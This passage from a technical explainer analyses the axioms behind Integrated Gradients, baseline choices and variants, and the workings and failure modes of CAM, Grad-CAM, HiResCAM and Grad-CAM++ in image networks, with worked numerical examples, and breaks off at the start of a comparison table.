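Lundstrom and colleagues repair the first step by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the score. Only averages of monotone path methods satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). They leave open whether the original axioms allow anything beyond averages of path methods once detours are permitted.

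Lerma and Lucas give a counterexample to the second step. Symmetry preservation applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so a method can follow a straight line in that case, bend the path in all others, and still preserve symmetry. They call the example artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line, but it shows that symmetry preservation leaves considerable freedom in choosing the path.

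In the min example, the six axioms permit more than one answer. At (1, 3), the straight path gives attributions of 1 and 0. Another method moves each feature from its baseline value to its input value in proportion to α raised to a power, where the power is one plus the size of the feature's total change. Features with equal values still move together, so this method preserves symmetry, and it also satisfies the other five axioms. Its path to (1, 3) is x₁ = α² and x₂ = 3α⁴. The minimum rises with x₂ from 0 to ⅓ and then with x₁ from ⅓ to 1, so the attributions are ⅔ for x₁ and ⅓ for x₂.

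Lerma and Lucas also correct the conditions for completeness. The 2017 paper requires the score to be continuous and to have a derivative almost everywhere, but Cantor's staircase function meets both requirements and still climbs from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas require the score's rate of change to be bounded and the score to have a derivative at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks meet the first of these requirements but can fail the second when the path runs along a kink.

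For min(x₁, x₂) this happens at the input (1, 1), where the whole straight path lies on the kink and Integrated Gradients is undefined. The attributions jump from 1 and 0 at (1, 1.01) to 0 and 0.99 at (1, 0.99), while the Shapley–Shubik attributions barely change, from ½ each to 0.495 each. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLU or max units, but cannot occur if the gradient changes at a bounded rate.

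### Repaired characterisations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that several other sets of assumptions do lead to Integrated Gradients alone, wherever it is defined:

| Assumptions | Methods considered |
|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance | Methods that use a single monotone path |
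| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality | All attribution methods with a baseline |
| Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b), non-decreasing positivity and symmetric monotonicity | All attribution methods with a baseline |
| A rule for dividing products of powers, and continuity under Taylor approximation | The same, but only for smooth (analytic) functions |

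Affine scale invariance means that attributions do not depend on a feature's units or zero point, so a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The method that gave ⅔ and ⅓ fails this requirement, because if x₂ is measured in units three times as large, its value becomes 1, the two powers become equal, and the attributions change to 1 and 0.

It also explains the first row of the table. When every feature differs from its baseline, changing the units and zero points can turn the baseline into (0, …, 0) and the input into (1, …, 1). All features then have equal values at both ends, so symmetry forces them to move together. The path is therefore a straight line, and it stays straight after converting back to the original units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried to fix the original claim by strengthening only the symmetry axiom, but found that this was not enough.

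The proportionality axiom applies when the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. It requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value. For example, if the score is (x₁ + x₂)³ and the input is (1, 3), the total is 64 and Integrated Gradients divides it into 16 and 48. The Shapley–Shubik method gives 19 and 45, so it fails the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more sensible for investors in a common fund than for a machine-learning model.

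Symmetric monotonicity requires that if feature i of one model has a slope no greater than that of feature j of another model everywhere between baseline and input, its attribution per unit of change must also be no greater. With this axiom, the theorem doesn't need non-decreasing positivity for smooth functions, but for ReLU networks it needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of monotonicity that avoids derivatives.

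The last row starts from simple products, such as a score of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. If both features rise from 0 to 2, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the total, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley–Shubik method gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the proportional split more equitable and the equal split naive. But there is also a case for the equal split, because setting either feature to zero makes the whole product zero.

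The axioms therefore exclude many methods but don't determine which of the remaining ones is right. The assumptions that single out Integrated Gradients nearly restate the choice they are meant to justify. Proportionality, for instance, treats features as interchangeable quantities that accumulate together. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) describes the same idea in terms of units, with Aumann–Shapley prices as the Shapley values of a game where every unit of every good is a separate player.

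This explains why x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0 for the minimum. If we divide x₁ into 100 small units and x₂ into 300 units of the same size, then add all 400 in random order, the running total for x₂ is almost always larger, so the minimum rises almost only when a unit of x₁ is added. The Shapley–Shubik method instead treats each feature as one indivisible player. Which description fits depends on whether a feature comes in degrees, like brightness, or is either present or absent, like a word.

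The straight path also needs less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that even one ordering of them would take 10,000 calls to the network. They also suspect that mixing input and baseline pixels could produce artefacts because the network has never seen such images. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, since no cost-sharing method satisfies every desirable property. They treat their axioms as a guide to where Integrated Gradients is suitable.

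### Choosing a baseline

None of these theorems determines which baseline to use. A feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, so the choice of baseline can exclude some pixels in advance. In an example from Lundstrom and colleagues, a black baseline gives a blackbird's black feathers zero attribution, even if the network recognises the bird by them. The map correctly shows what brightening the pixels from black contributed, but a reader may take it to show which parts of the photograph mattered.

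Other baselines change the comparison and the pixels it ignores:

| Baseline | What the attributions compare the image with | Pixels that get zero automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Darkness | Black pixels |
| White | A blank bright image | White pixels |
| Blurred copy | The same scene without fine detail | Pixels that blurring leaves unchanged |
| One noise image | One random pattern | Pixels that happen to match the pattern |
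| Average over training images | Typical data | Usually none, but see the linear case below |

A blurred baseline does not necessarily solve the blackbird problem. Blurring hardly changes the middle of a large, evenly black area, so those pixels still get almost no attribution, while edges and texture can get a lot. If the baseline is a single noise image, each pixel's attribution depends partly on a random number. Averaging over many noise images reduces the influence of any one pattern. Lundstrom and colleagues cite a 2020 study of blurred, Gaussian-noise and uniform-noise baselines by Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, and a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the results for black and white baselines.

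Averaging the attributions from a black and a white baseline can move the blind spot from black and white pixels to mid-grey ones. Suppose a linear model multiplies a pixel's value v, between 0 and 1, by a weight w. The attribution is wv with a black baseline and w(v − 1) with a white one. The average is w(v − ½), so mid-grey pixels get zero, just as they would with a mid-grey baseline. In a nonlinear network, the average slopes along the two paths usually differ, so mid-grey pixels need not get exactly zero.

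Expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, uses training images as baselines and averages the resulting attributions. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, it does this because plain black and plain white images lie outside the data the network was trained on. The averaged attributions sum to the input's score minus the baselines' average score, which is a modified form of completeness. If the photograph scores 0.9 and the training images average 0.1, the attributions sum to 0.8. In a linear model, a pixel gets zero attribution if it equals its average value in the training data.

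An average also combines the results of several different comparisons. In the first section's example of x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the attributions were ½ and ½ from (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from (1, 0). If both baselines are equally common, the averages are ¼ and ¾, which match neither comparison. Averaging is reasonable for a question about typical data, but less useful to someone who wants to know why one photograph got a different score from another particular photograph. The natural baseline for that question is the second photograph.

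Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to score near zero and to contain no signal. In their example, a tiny, carefully designed perturbation gives a picture of a microscope a zero score for "elephant". If this picture were the baseline, the attributions could include artefacts of the perturbation. Their paper accepts both black and noise images as baselines, but black may give cleaner pictures of edges. That only improves how the attributions look, and a black baseline gives no attribution to black pixels, such as those of the blackbird.

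For text, they recommend replacing each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, with zeros. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the least important word possible. A sequence of zero vectors is not valid text, unlike a black image, which is a valid picture. In their translation experiment, they kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence and set all other embeddings to zero.

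With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gave informative results for a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. As expected, "how many" contributed to predicting a number. But the name "charles" contributed to predicting a yes-or-no answer, an association that Sundararajan and colleagues consider undesirable.

### What the main variants change

Many variants try to make the maps less noisy. In one, Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the input several times and average the resulting attributions. This smooths out rapid changes in the gradient around the input but does not fix the black-pixel problem.

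Other variants change the path. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, to avoid the information that a separate baseline image might introduce. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) chooses a path that avoids large gradients, where the straight line may pick up noise. The paper proves that this preserves symmetry for symmetric features whose values stay equal along the whole path. But the path depends on the network, so the attributions for the sum of two networks may not equal the sum of their attributions. *IDGI*, from the previous section, keeps the path but divides each step's change in score in proportion to the squared gradients.

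Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, address a different fault: imperceptible changes to an image can alter its map drastically while the prediction stays the same. At each step along the path, they give feature i the following share of the change in score, where gᵢ is its partial derivative:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

The temperature parameter τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. A small τ concentrates them on the features with the steepest slopes, and a large τ makes them nearly equal. Spreading the shares more evenly limits how much an irregular gradient can change the map. Myana and colleagues show that their bound on this part of the change shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. The theory does not determine the best τ, so they chose it by experiment and found that τ = 3 worked well for several networks.

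The shares sum to 1 at every step, so completeness still holds. Sensitivity (b) fails because exp(0) is 1, so a feature with no effect still gets a share. If the score is x₁ and the network ignores x₂, the gradient is (1, 0). With τ = 3, x₁ gets 58% of the change and x₂ gets 42%. Doubling the score changes the shares to 79% and 21%, so linearity fails too. On the other hand, the formula no longer multiplies by the feature's distance from the baseline, so a black pixel can get a nonzero attribution even with a black baseline.

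Myana and colleagues report that, across eleven image classifiers, their method improved on the next-best method by an average of about 47-fold in stability and about 24% in agreement with object location. On tests that add or remove pixels in order of attribution, its average lead was only 0.44%. Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a very large τ would produce an almost uniform map that hardly changes whatever the network computes. Agreement with object location is relevant to plausibility, but a network can also rely on the background.

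### Attributing to internal activations

The same integral can divide the change in score among the units of a hidden layer. As the input moves along the straight line, the layer's activations trace their own path. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses this path to define Integrated Gradients for any intermediate layer. A hidden unit's attribution is the slope of the score with respect to that unit, multiplied by the rate at which the unit changes and integrated along the path. Dhamdhere and colleagues had introduced this quantity in 2018 as "conductance". The activations may rise and fall along the way, so paths with detours, which were a problem for the uniqueness claims, occur naturally inside a network.

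The toy network from the first section shows how this works. Its score is 3h₁ − 2h₂ + 4h₃, and on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) the third unit stays inactive. The contribution of each input can be split by the hidden unit it passes through:

| | From x₁ | From x₂ | Total for the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Through h₂ | −8 | 2 | −6 |
| Through h₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for the input** | −2 | 5 | 3 |

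The bottom row contains the ordinary Integrated Gradients attributions, and the last column contains the conductances. Each sums to the score. The table also shows that the small attribution of x₁ is the difference between two larger effects, which the input attributions alone would not show.

Lundstrom and colleagues used this breakdown to find the units responsible for one region of a map. In a picture of two traffic lights, they ranked the units of a convolutional layer by contribution to the attributions around the right-hand light, then switched off the top 1%. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attributions moved to the left-hand light. When they instead ranked the units by conductance for the whole image, switching off the top 1% lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the attributions.

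The first result suggests that the ranking found units specific to one light, but it comes from a single picture, and Integrated Gradients was used both to select the units and to measure the effect on the map. Measuring accuracy on many images is a more independent test. When Lundstrom and colleagues removed units of a convolutional layer in descending order of average conductance, accuracy fell rapidly. Ascending order generally preserved accuracy better than random removal. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference, perhaps because importance was spread evenly among its units.

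In a language model, the baseline can be another prompt. For example, comparing "The capital of France is" with "The capital of Italy is" can help identify which internal activations favour "Paris" over "Rome". Edge attribution patching with Integrated Gradients applies this idea to the connections between a model's components. It multiplies the difference in the sending component's output between the two prompts by the average gradient at the receiving component, calculated over inputs between the two prompts' embeddings.

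When an activation does not change at a constant rate, multiplying its total change by the average gradient gives only an approximation. Suppose a hidden activation is h = α² and the score is h². Both rise from 0 to 1 as α does, but the average slope of the score with respect to h is ⅔, so the product is ⅔ instead of 1. Conductance gives exactly 1 because it multiplies the slope by the activation's rate of change at every point before averaging.

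## What does Grad-CAM compute?

Like conductance, Grad-CAM explains a score through the activations of a hidden layer, but it combines them into one value for each position in the image. It uses the gradient at a single input, so it needs no baseline or path. The method extends class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks with a particular kind of final stage.

### Class activation mapping

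Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for convolutional networks that end in a pooling head. The head first replaces each feature map with its average over all positions (global average pooling). It then computes the logit of each class as a weighted sum of these averages. If Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of feature map k at position (i, j), Z is the number of positions and wₖ is the weight that the class gives to map k, the logit is

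S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

Swapping the order of the sums gives

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ (Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

The expression in brackets is the value of the CAM map at position (i, j), so the logit is exactly the average of the map. (Zhou and colleagues set the bias of the final layer to zero and write the pooling as a sum, so in their notation the map adds up to the logit.)

Many networks of the time ended instead in several dense layers, in which every output depends on every activation. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the last layers of three standard image classifiers (AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet), added a convolutional layer and a pooling head, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million images. In most cases this raised the classification error by 1 to 2 percentage points.

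The type of pooling also affected where the network responded. With average pooling, every part of an object that the network recognises raises the score, whereas with max pooling only the strongest response counts. Using the maps to draw boxes around objects gave a top-5 error of 43.0% for GoogLeNet with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling.

### The steps of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a pooling head by using averaged gradients in place of its weights. The method has six steps:

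1. Choose a score y, usually the logit of a class, and a convolutional layer, usually the last one.
2. Run the image through the network, store the layer's feature maps, and backpropagate from y to obtain the gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ at every position of every map.
3. Average the gradients of each map over its positions, which gives one weight per map: cₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights: Σₖ cₖ Aᵏ.
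5. Apply a ReLU to the result.
6. Scale the result to lie between 0 and 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

This takes one forward pass and a backward pass through only the last part of the network. The score can be any differentiable output, so the method also applies to networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the red lower part and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap.

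For a network with a pooling head, Grad-CAM gives the same picture as CAM. The derivative of the logit with respect to Aᵏᵢⱼ is wₖ/Z at every position, so its average, cₖ, is also wₖ/Z. The weighted sum in step 4 is therefore the CAM map divided by Z, and the scaling in step 6 removes the factor of 1/Z.

### An example with a pooling head

Suppose the last convolutional layer produces two feature maps with two rows and two columns each:

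A¹ = [1, 0; 0, 2] and A² = [0, 3; 1, 0]

The semicolon separates the rows. The pooling head gives the two maps weights of 2 and −1. The maps average 0.75 and 1, so the score is 2 × 0.75 − 1 × 1 = 0.5. Each map has four positions, so the gradients are 2/4 = 0.5 everywhere in the first map and −1/4 = −0.25 everywhere in the second. These are also the channel weights.

| Position | A¹ | A² | 0.5 × A¹ | −0.25 × A² | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
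|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The final map is [0.5, 0; 0, 1]. The values add up to the score of 0.5 before the ReLU, but to 1.5 after it. The ReLU removes the evidence against the class, so the top right position, which lowered the score by 0.75, looks the same on the map as a position with no effect.

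Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by saying that negative positions probably belong to other classes. They also reverse the sign of the gradients to produce a "counterfactual" map, which shows the regions that count against the class. In the example this map is [0, 0.75; 0.25, 0].

If a second class has weights −1 and 2 on the same feature maps, its score is 1.25 and its map is [0, 1.5; 0.5, 0], which highlights the other two positions. Grad-CAM can therefore produce different maps for "cat" and "dog" from the same photograph, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation produced nearly identical pictures for the two classes.

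Scaling the map between 0 and 1 removes information about the size of the score. Multiplying both head weights by ten would raise the score from 0.5 to 5 without changing the scaled map. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network assigned a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and almost none to the two animals. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still marked where each animal was. They regard this as robustness, but it also means a clear map for a class is no evidence that the network favours that class.

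### When averaging misleads

Averaging is harmless in the example because a pooling head treats all positions of a feature map alike. A dense layer, however, can give each position its own weight. Suppose a single feature map has two positions with activations 1 and 2, and a dense layer multiplies them by 3 and −1. The score is then 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1.

| | First position | Second position | Sum |
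|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 | |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 | |
| Grad-CAM (activation × average gradient) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| HiResCAM (activation × own gradient) | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The average gradient is 1, so the Grad-CAM map is (1, 2). Its hottest position is the one that lowered the score by 2.

Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and proposed HiResCAM, the method in the last row. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, then sums the results across feature maps. Grad-CAM has a single weight for each feature map, so the map's contribution to the heatmap must follow the pattern of its activations, or the reverse of that pattern if the weight is negative. Grad-CAM therefore cannot show that a feature raises the class score in one place and lowers it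 in another.

The example also shows that Grad-CAM lacks completeness. If all activations were zero, the score would change by 1, to 0, so the map's values should add up to 1. They add up to 3. In the special case of the pooling head without a bias, the values before the ReLU do add up to the score.

Grad-CAM also doesn't satisfy implementation invariance. Suppose a second network pads the feature map with a third position that is always 0, and its dense layer gives that position a weight of −5. The weight always multiplies 0, so the two networks compute the same score for every input. But the gradients are now 3, −1 and −5, with an average of −1, so the weighted map is (−1, −2, 0) and is blank after the ReLU. HiResCAM gives 3, −2 and 0, so the padding doesn't affect it. But HiResCAM can still depend on how a network is built. If a network shifted its feature maps by one position and adjusted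 its dense layer to compensate, the heat would move even though the score stayed the same.

### Heat where the network is blind

Grad-CAM can even highlight a position that has no effect on the score. If the dense weights in the example were 3 and 0, the average gradient would be 1.5 and the map would be (1.5, 3). The second position would have the higher value, although its weight is 0.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a trained network. They modified VGG-16, a classifier whose convolutional layers feed three dense layers, by fixing at zero all the weights that connect the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps to the first dense layer. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs with a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, although nothing in the bottom 24% of an image could affect its output. They then gave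 it images containing two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the invisible part. Grad-CAM highlighted a large portion of the lower part.

They also prove a result about a small untrained network that ignores the lower half of its feature maps. If it has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at every position where the image is not black, including in the ignored half. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because with random weights the value before the final ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the average has to be positive. Random weights can't explain the heat in the trained network.

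### What HiResCAM guarantees

For a network that ends in a single dense layer, Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact at the last convolutional layer. The logit is a sum of activations times weights, plus a bias, and the gradients are the weights. HiResCAM therefore just arranges the terms of that sum by position. How much this matters depends on how the network ends:

| End of the network | Examples | Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer |
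|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling head | ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | Same map as CAM | Same map as CAM |
| One dense layer without pooling | Variants that Draelos and Carin built | Can mislead | Exact |
| Several dense layers | AlexNet, VGG-16 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The objection to averaging therefore does not apply to a standard ResNet at its last convolutional layer. It does apply to VGG-16, which Selvaraju and colleagues used in many of their experiments, but HiResCAM has no guarantee for that network either.

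HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to the activations of a hidden layer, so it has the same saturation problem when the score isn't a linear function of those activations. Where the score has levelled off and all the gradients are zero, both HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give a blank map.

Draelos and Carin also compared the two methods on networks with one dense layer. They report that the distance between the HiResCAM map and the locations the model used was always zero, but this result follows from the proof, not from the experiment. In two chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. The lungs are more plausible, but a network could have learned to rely on something else, so the algebra supports HiResCAM more strongly than such images do.

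### How well does Grad-CAM locate objects?

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the ImageNet localisation task, where a network must name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. They used a network trained only on image labels, kept the parts of the Grad-CAM map above 15% of its maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected region.

| Method | Network | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
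|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| CAM | VGG-16 with a pooling head | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM did slightly better than CAM on the top-1 measure and slightly worse on the top-5 measure. Its top-1 lead comes from the classifier, because an answer counts only if both the class and the box are right, and the original VGG-16 used by Grad-CAM classifies more images correctly than the version with a pooling head used by CAM. Among the images that each network classified correctly, the box was right for about 62% with Grad-CAM and 64% with CAM. Grad-CAM's practical advantage is that it localises objects nearly as well as CAM without retraining the network or reducing its classification accuracy.

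They also tested changes to one part of the method at a time. These tests used one crop of each image instead of ten, so the standard method's error is higher than in the table above.

| Version | Top-1 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Standard Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| Without the ReLU in step 5 | 74.98% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Maximum of the gradients instead of the average | 59.96% |
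| Backward pass of Guided Backpropagation | 59.14% |
| Backward pass of deconvolution | 83.95% |

Removing the ReLU had a large effect, which supports the view that negative values often belong to other objects. But two versions that do not use the actual derivatives did slightly better than the standard one. Selvaraju and colleagues still prefer the standard method because the maps from absolute gradients looked a bit worse, and the backward pass of Guided Backpropagation made the maps for different classes harder to tell apart. They point out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test hardly penalises a map that confuses two.

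Draelos and Carin reject localisation as a measure of correctness, since a network may rely on the background. Their results support this. In the two networks where HiResCAM is exact, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped more with the outline of the object than HiResCAM's did (31.8% against 29.1% in one network and 29.4% against 28.9% in the other). In a survey, people also judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Averaging the gradients tends to spread the highlighting over more of the object, which is useful for finding objects but misleading about which parts the network used.

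### Which layer, and how fine a map?

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend computing Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Late convolutional layers respond to whole parts of objects, such as a head or a wheel, while early layers respond to edges and textures, and dense layers no longer preserve position. They compared layers on a few pictures. In VGG-16 and AlexNet, the maps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse at locating the cat when computed from earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the size of the feature maps changed.

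There is also a mathematical reason to use the last convolutional layer. When only a pooling head or one dense layer follows it, the score is a linear function of its activations, so the gradient describes their whole effect on the score. Activations from an earlier layer still pass through further ReLUs, so the gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

The last convolutional layer also has the coarsest map. In VGG-16, which takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, this layer has 14 by 14 positions, so each position corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. GoogLeNet has 7 by 7 positions, so each block is 32 by 32 pixels. Published heatmaps have smooth outlines because enlarging the map fills in values between neighbouring positions, which adds no information about the network.

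Coarse maps are worse at locating objects. When Zhou and colleagues cut GoogLeNet off at an earlier layer to get a map of 14 by 14 positions, its top-5 localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though its classification error rose. They attribute the improvement to the resolution, but they had also added a layer and retrained the network. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to help train a network that outlines objects. The network missed the thin frames of bicycles, and they suggest this was because the maps had only 14 by 14 positions.

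Enlarging the map also assumes that each position describes the pixels directly beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", though it adds that convolutional networks do roughly preserve location. The match can be very rough: when Taimeskhanov and colleagues disconnected 9 of the map's 14 rows (64%) in their masked network, only 24% of the image became invisible to it. Each activation depends on a region of the image much larger than its own block, so pixels below the masked boundary could still affect the score through the rows above it. A high value on a Grad-CAM map may therefore come from pixels some distance away.

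### Guided Grad-CAM

To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a Guided Backpropagation picture of the same image. They call the result Guided Grad-CAM. For "tiger cat", Grad-CAM alone marks the cat's region, while Guided Grad-CAM shows its stripes, ears and eyes. The dog next to the cat disappears because the Grad-CAM map is close to zero there.

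When the two maps are multiplied, Grad-CAM determines which region remains, and Guided Backpropagation determines the pattern within it. For example, if a region has a Grad-CAM value of 0.5 and four of its pixels have Guided Backpropagation values of 4, 0, 2 and 0, the products are 2, 0, 1 and 0, so the ratio between the pixels is unchanged.

The picture is weak evidence for Selvaraju and colleagues' claim that the stripes are important for predicting this kind of cat, though the claim may well be true. They report that Guided Backpropagation's output looks nearly the same whichever class it starts from, so the stripes would also stand out in the picture for another class, as long as Grad-CAM highlighted the cat.

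### Grad-CAM++

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) set out to fix two other faults they found in Grad-CAM: it often marks only part of an object, and it can miss some objects when a photograph contains several of the same class.

They illustrate the cause with three feature maps of 80 positions each, which respond to different objects. The maps have 15, 4 and 2 active positions, and the activation and gradient are both 1 at active positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all 80 positions, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest object therefore appears 7.5 times fainter than the largest, although the network responds equally strongly to each active position.

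Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. If gᵏᵢⱼ is the gradient of the logit at position (i, j) of map k, the channel weight is, up to a factor that scaling removes,

cₖ = Σᵢⱼ aᵏᵢⱼ × ReLU(gᵏᵢⱼ), where aᵏᵢⱼ = 1 / (2 + gᵏᵢⱼ × Σ Aᵏ)

Here Σ Aᵏ is the sum of all activations in map k, and aᵏᵢⱼ is set to zero where the gradient is zero. In the example, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4 (about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5), which are much closer together.

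Grad-CAM++ located objects better than Grad-CAM on photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset. With a threshold of 25% of the maximum, the overlap between the map and the boxes around the objects was 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.28 for Grad-CAM. With no threshold, the overlap was 0.34 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, dispute the explanation for this improvement. They found several errors in the derivation of the formula. For example, the derivation treats the factors aᵏᵢⱼ as constants when differentiating, although they depend on the activations. More importantly, the formula has little effect in practice. In VGG-16, the second term of the denominator is usually small compared with 2, so nearly all the factors are close to ½. In one image they ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, apart from outliers.

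With every factor equal to ½, the weights in the example with three maps would be 7.5, 2 and 1. These have the same ratios as the Grad-CAM weights, so the smallest object would be as faint as before. The only remaining difference is that Grad-CAM++ removes negative gradients.

Lerma and Lucas tested this by darkening the parts of 4,219 photographs that each map marked as unimportant and comparing the network's probability for the correct class. With maps computed from probabilities, this probability was on average 1.27 times as high for Grad-CAM++ as for Grad-CAM, and 1.25 times as high for ordinary Grad-CAM with only positive gradients. With maps computed from logits, the figures were 1.24 and 1.16, so using only positive gradients accounted for most of the gain. The Grad-CAM++ formula can also fail badly when its denominator is close to zero. Over 10,000 images, its factors ranged from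 about −1.4 million to 560,000.

Grad-CAM++ still uses one weight per feature map, so it does not solve the problem of averaging. For activations of (1, 2) and dense weights of (3, −1), it discards the negative gradient and gives the map a weight of 3/11. The resulting heatmap is (0.27, 0.55), where the position that lowered the score again has the highest value.

Lerma and Lucas also found programs labelled Grad-CAM that use only positive gradients, and others that take gradients of the softmax probability instead of the logit, which can change the map. If a paper reports a "Grad-CAM" map without these details, readers can't tell which calculation produced it.

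### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM is even more ambiguous for vision transformers. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. Its layers use attention to mix information between tokens by computing weighted averages of them. The classifier often computes its score from an extra class token that does not belong to any patch.

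To apply Grad-CAM, one can arrange the patch tokens in a grid and treat each position in their lists of numbers as a feature map. But if the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens at the output of the last layer have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. The user then has to take the tokens from an earlier point. The numbers in a token can also be negative, unlike activations after a ReLU. A negative weight times a negative number adds heat to the map, so heat no longer means that a feature is present and raises the score.

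*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audits how researchers handle such choices. It lists papers from leading conferences between 2021 and 2023, many of which apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers without citing any version designed for them. Many also use the same software library, pytorch-grad-cam.

Some transformers suit Grad-CAM better. The Swin Transformer applies attention within small windows and merges neighbouring patches from stage to stage, so it ends with a spatial grid much like that of a convolutional network. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) therefore argue that whether Grad-CAM fits a network depends on the structure of its final layers, not on whether it uses convolution or attention. But a suitable structure does not guarantee a useful map. For their 64 by 64 pixel images of defects on silicon wafers,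 the Swin network's last grid had only 2 by 2 positions, so Grad-CAM could at best point to a quarter of the image.

Jia and colleagues compared methods by deleting pixels in order of the importance each map gave them and measuring the area under the curve of the network's score, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on Swin and two convolutional networks. Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, scored 0.211 on a standard vision transformer. The networks differed as well as the methods, but a third method, which uses only the network's responses to randomly masked images, scored about 0.1 on all four networks. This suggests that the gap came mainly from the explanation methods. However, the order of the networks reversed when the deleted pixels were blurred instead of set to zero, so the result does not establish that Grad-CAM is less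 faithful than Attention Rollout.

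## How does attributing a prediction differ from optimising with gradients?

Training, adversarial attacks, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM all compute derivatives by backpropagation. They differ in which derivatives they compute and in what they do with them:

| Procedure | Function differentiated | With respect to | At which points | What changes | Result |
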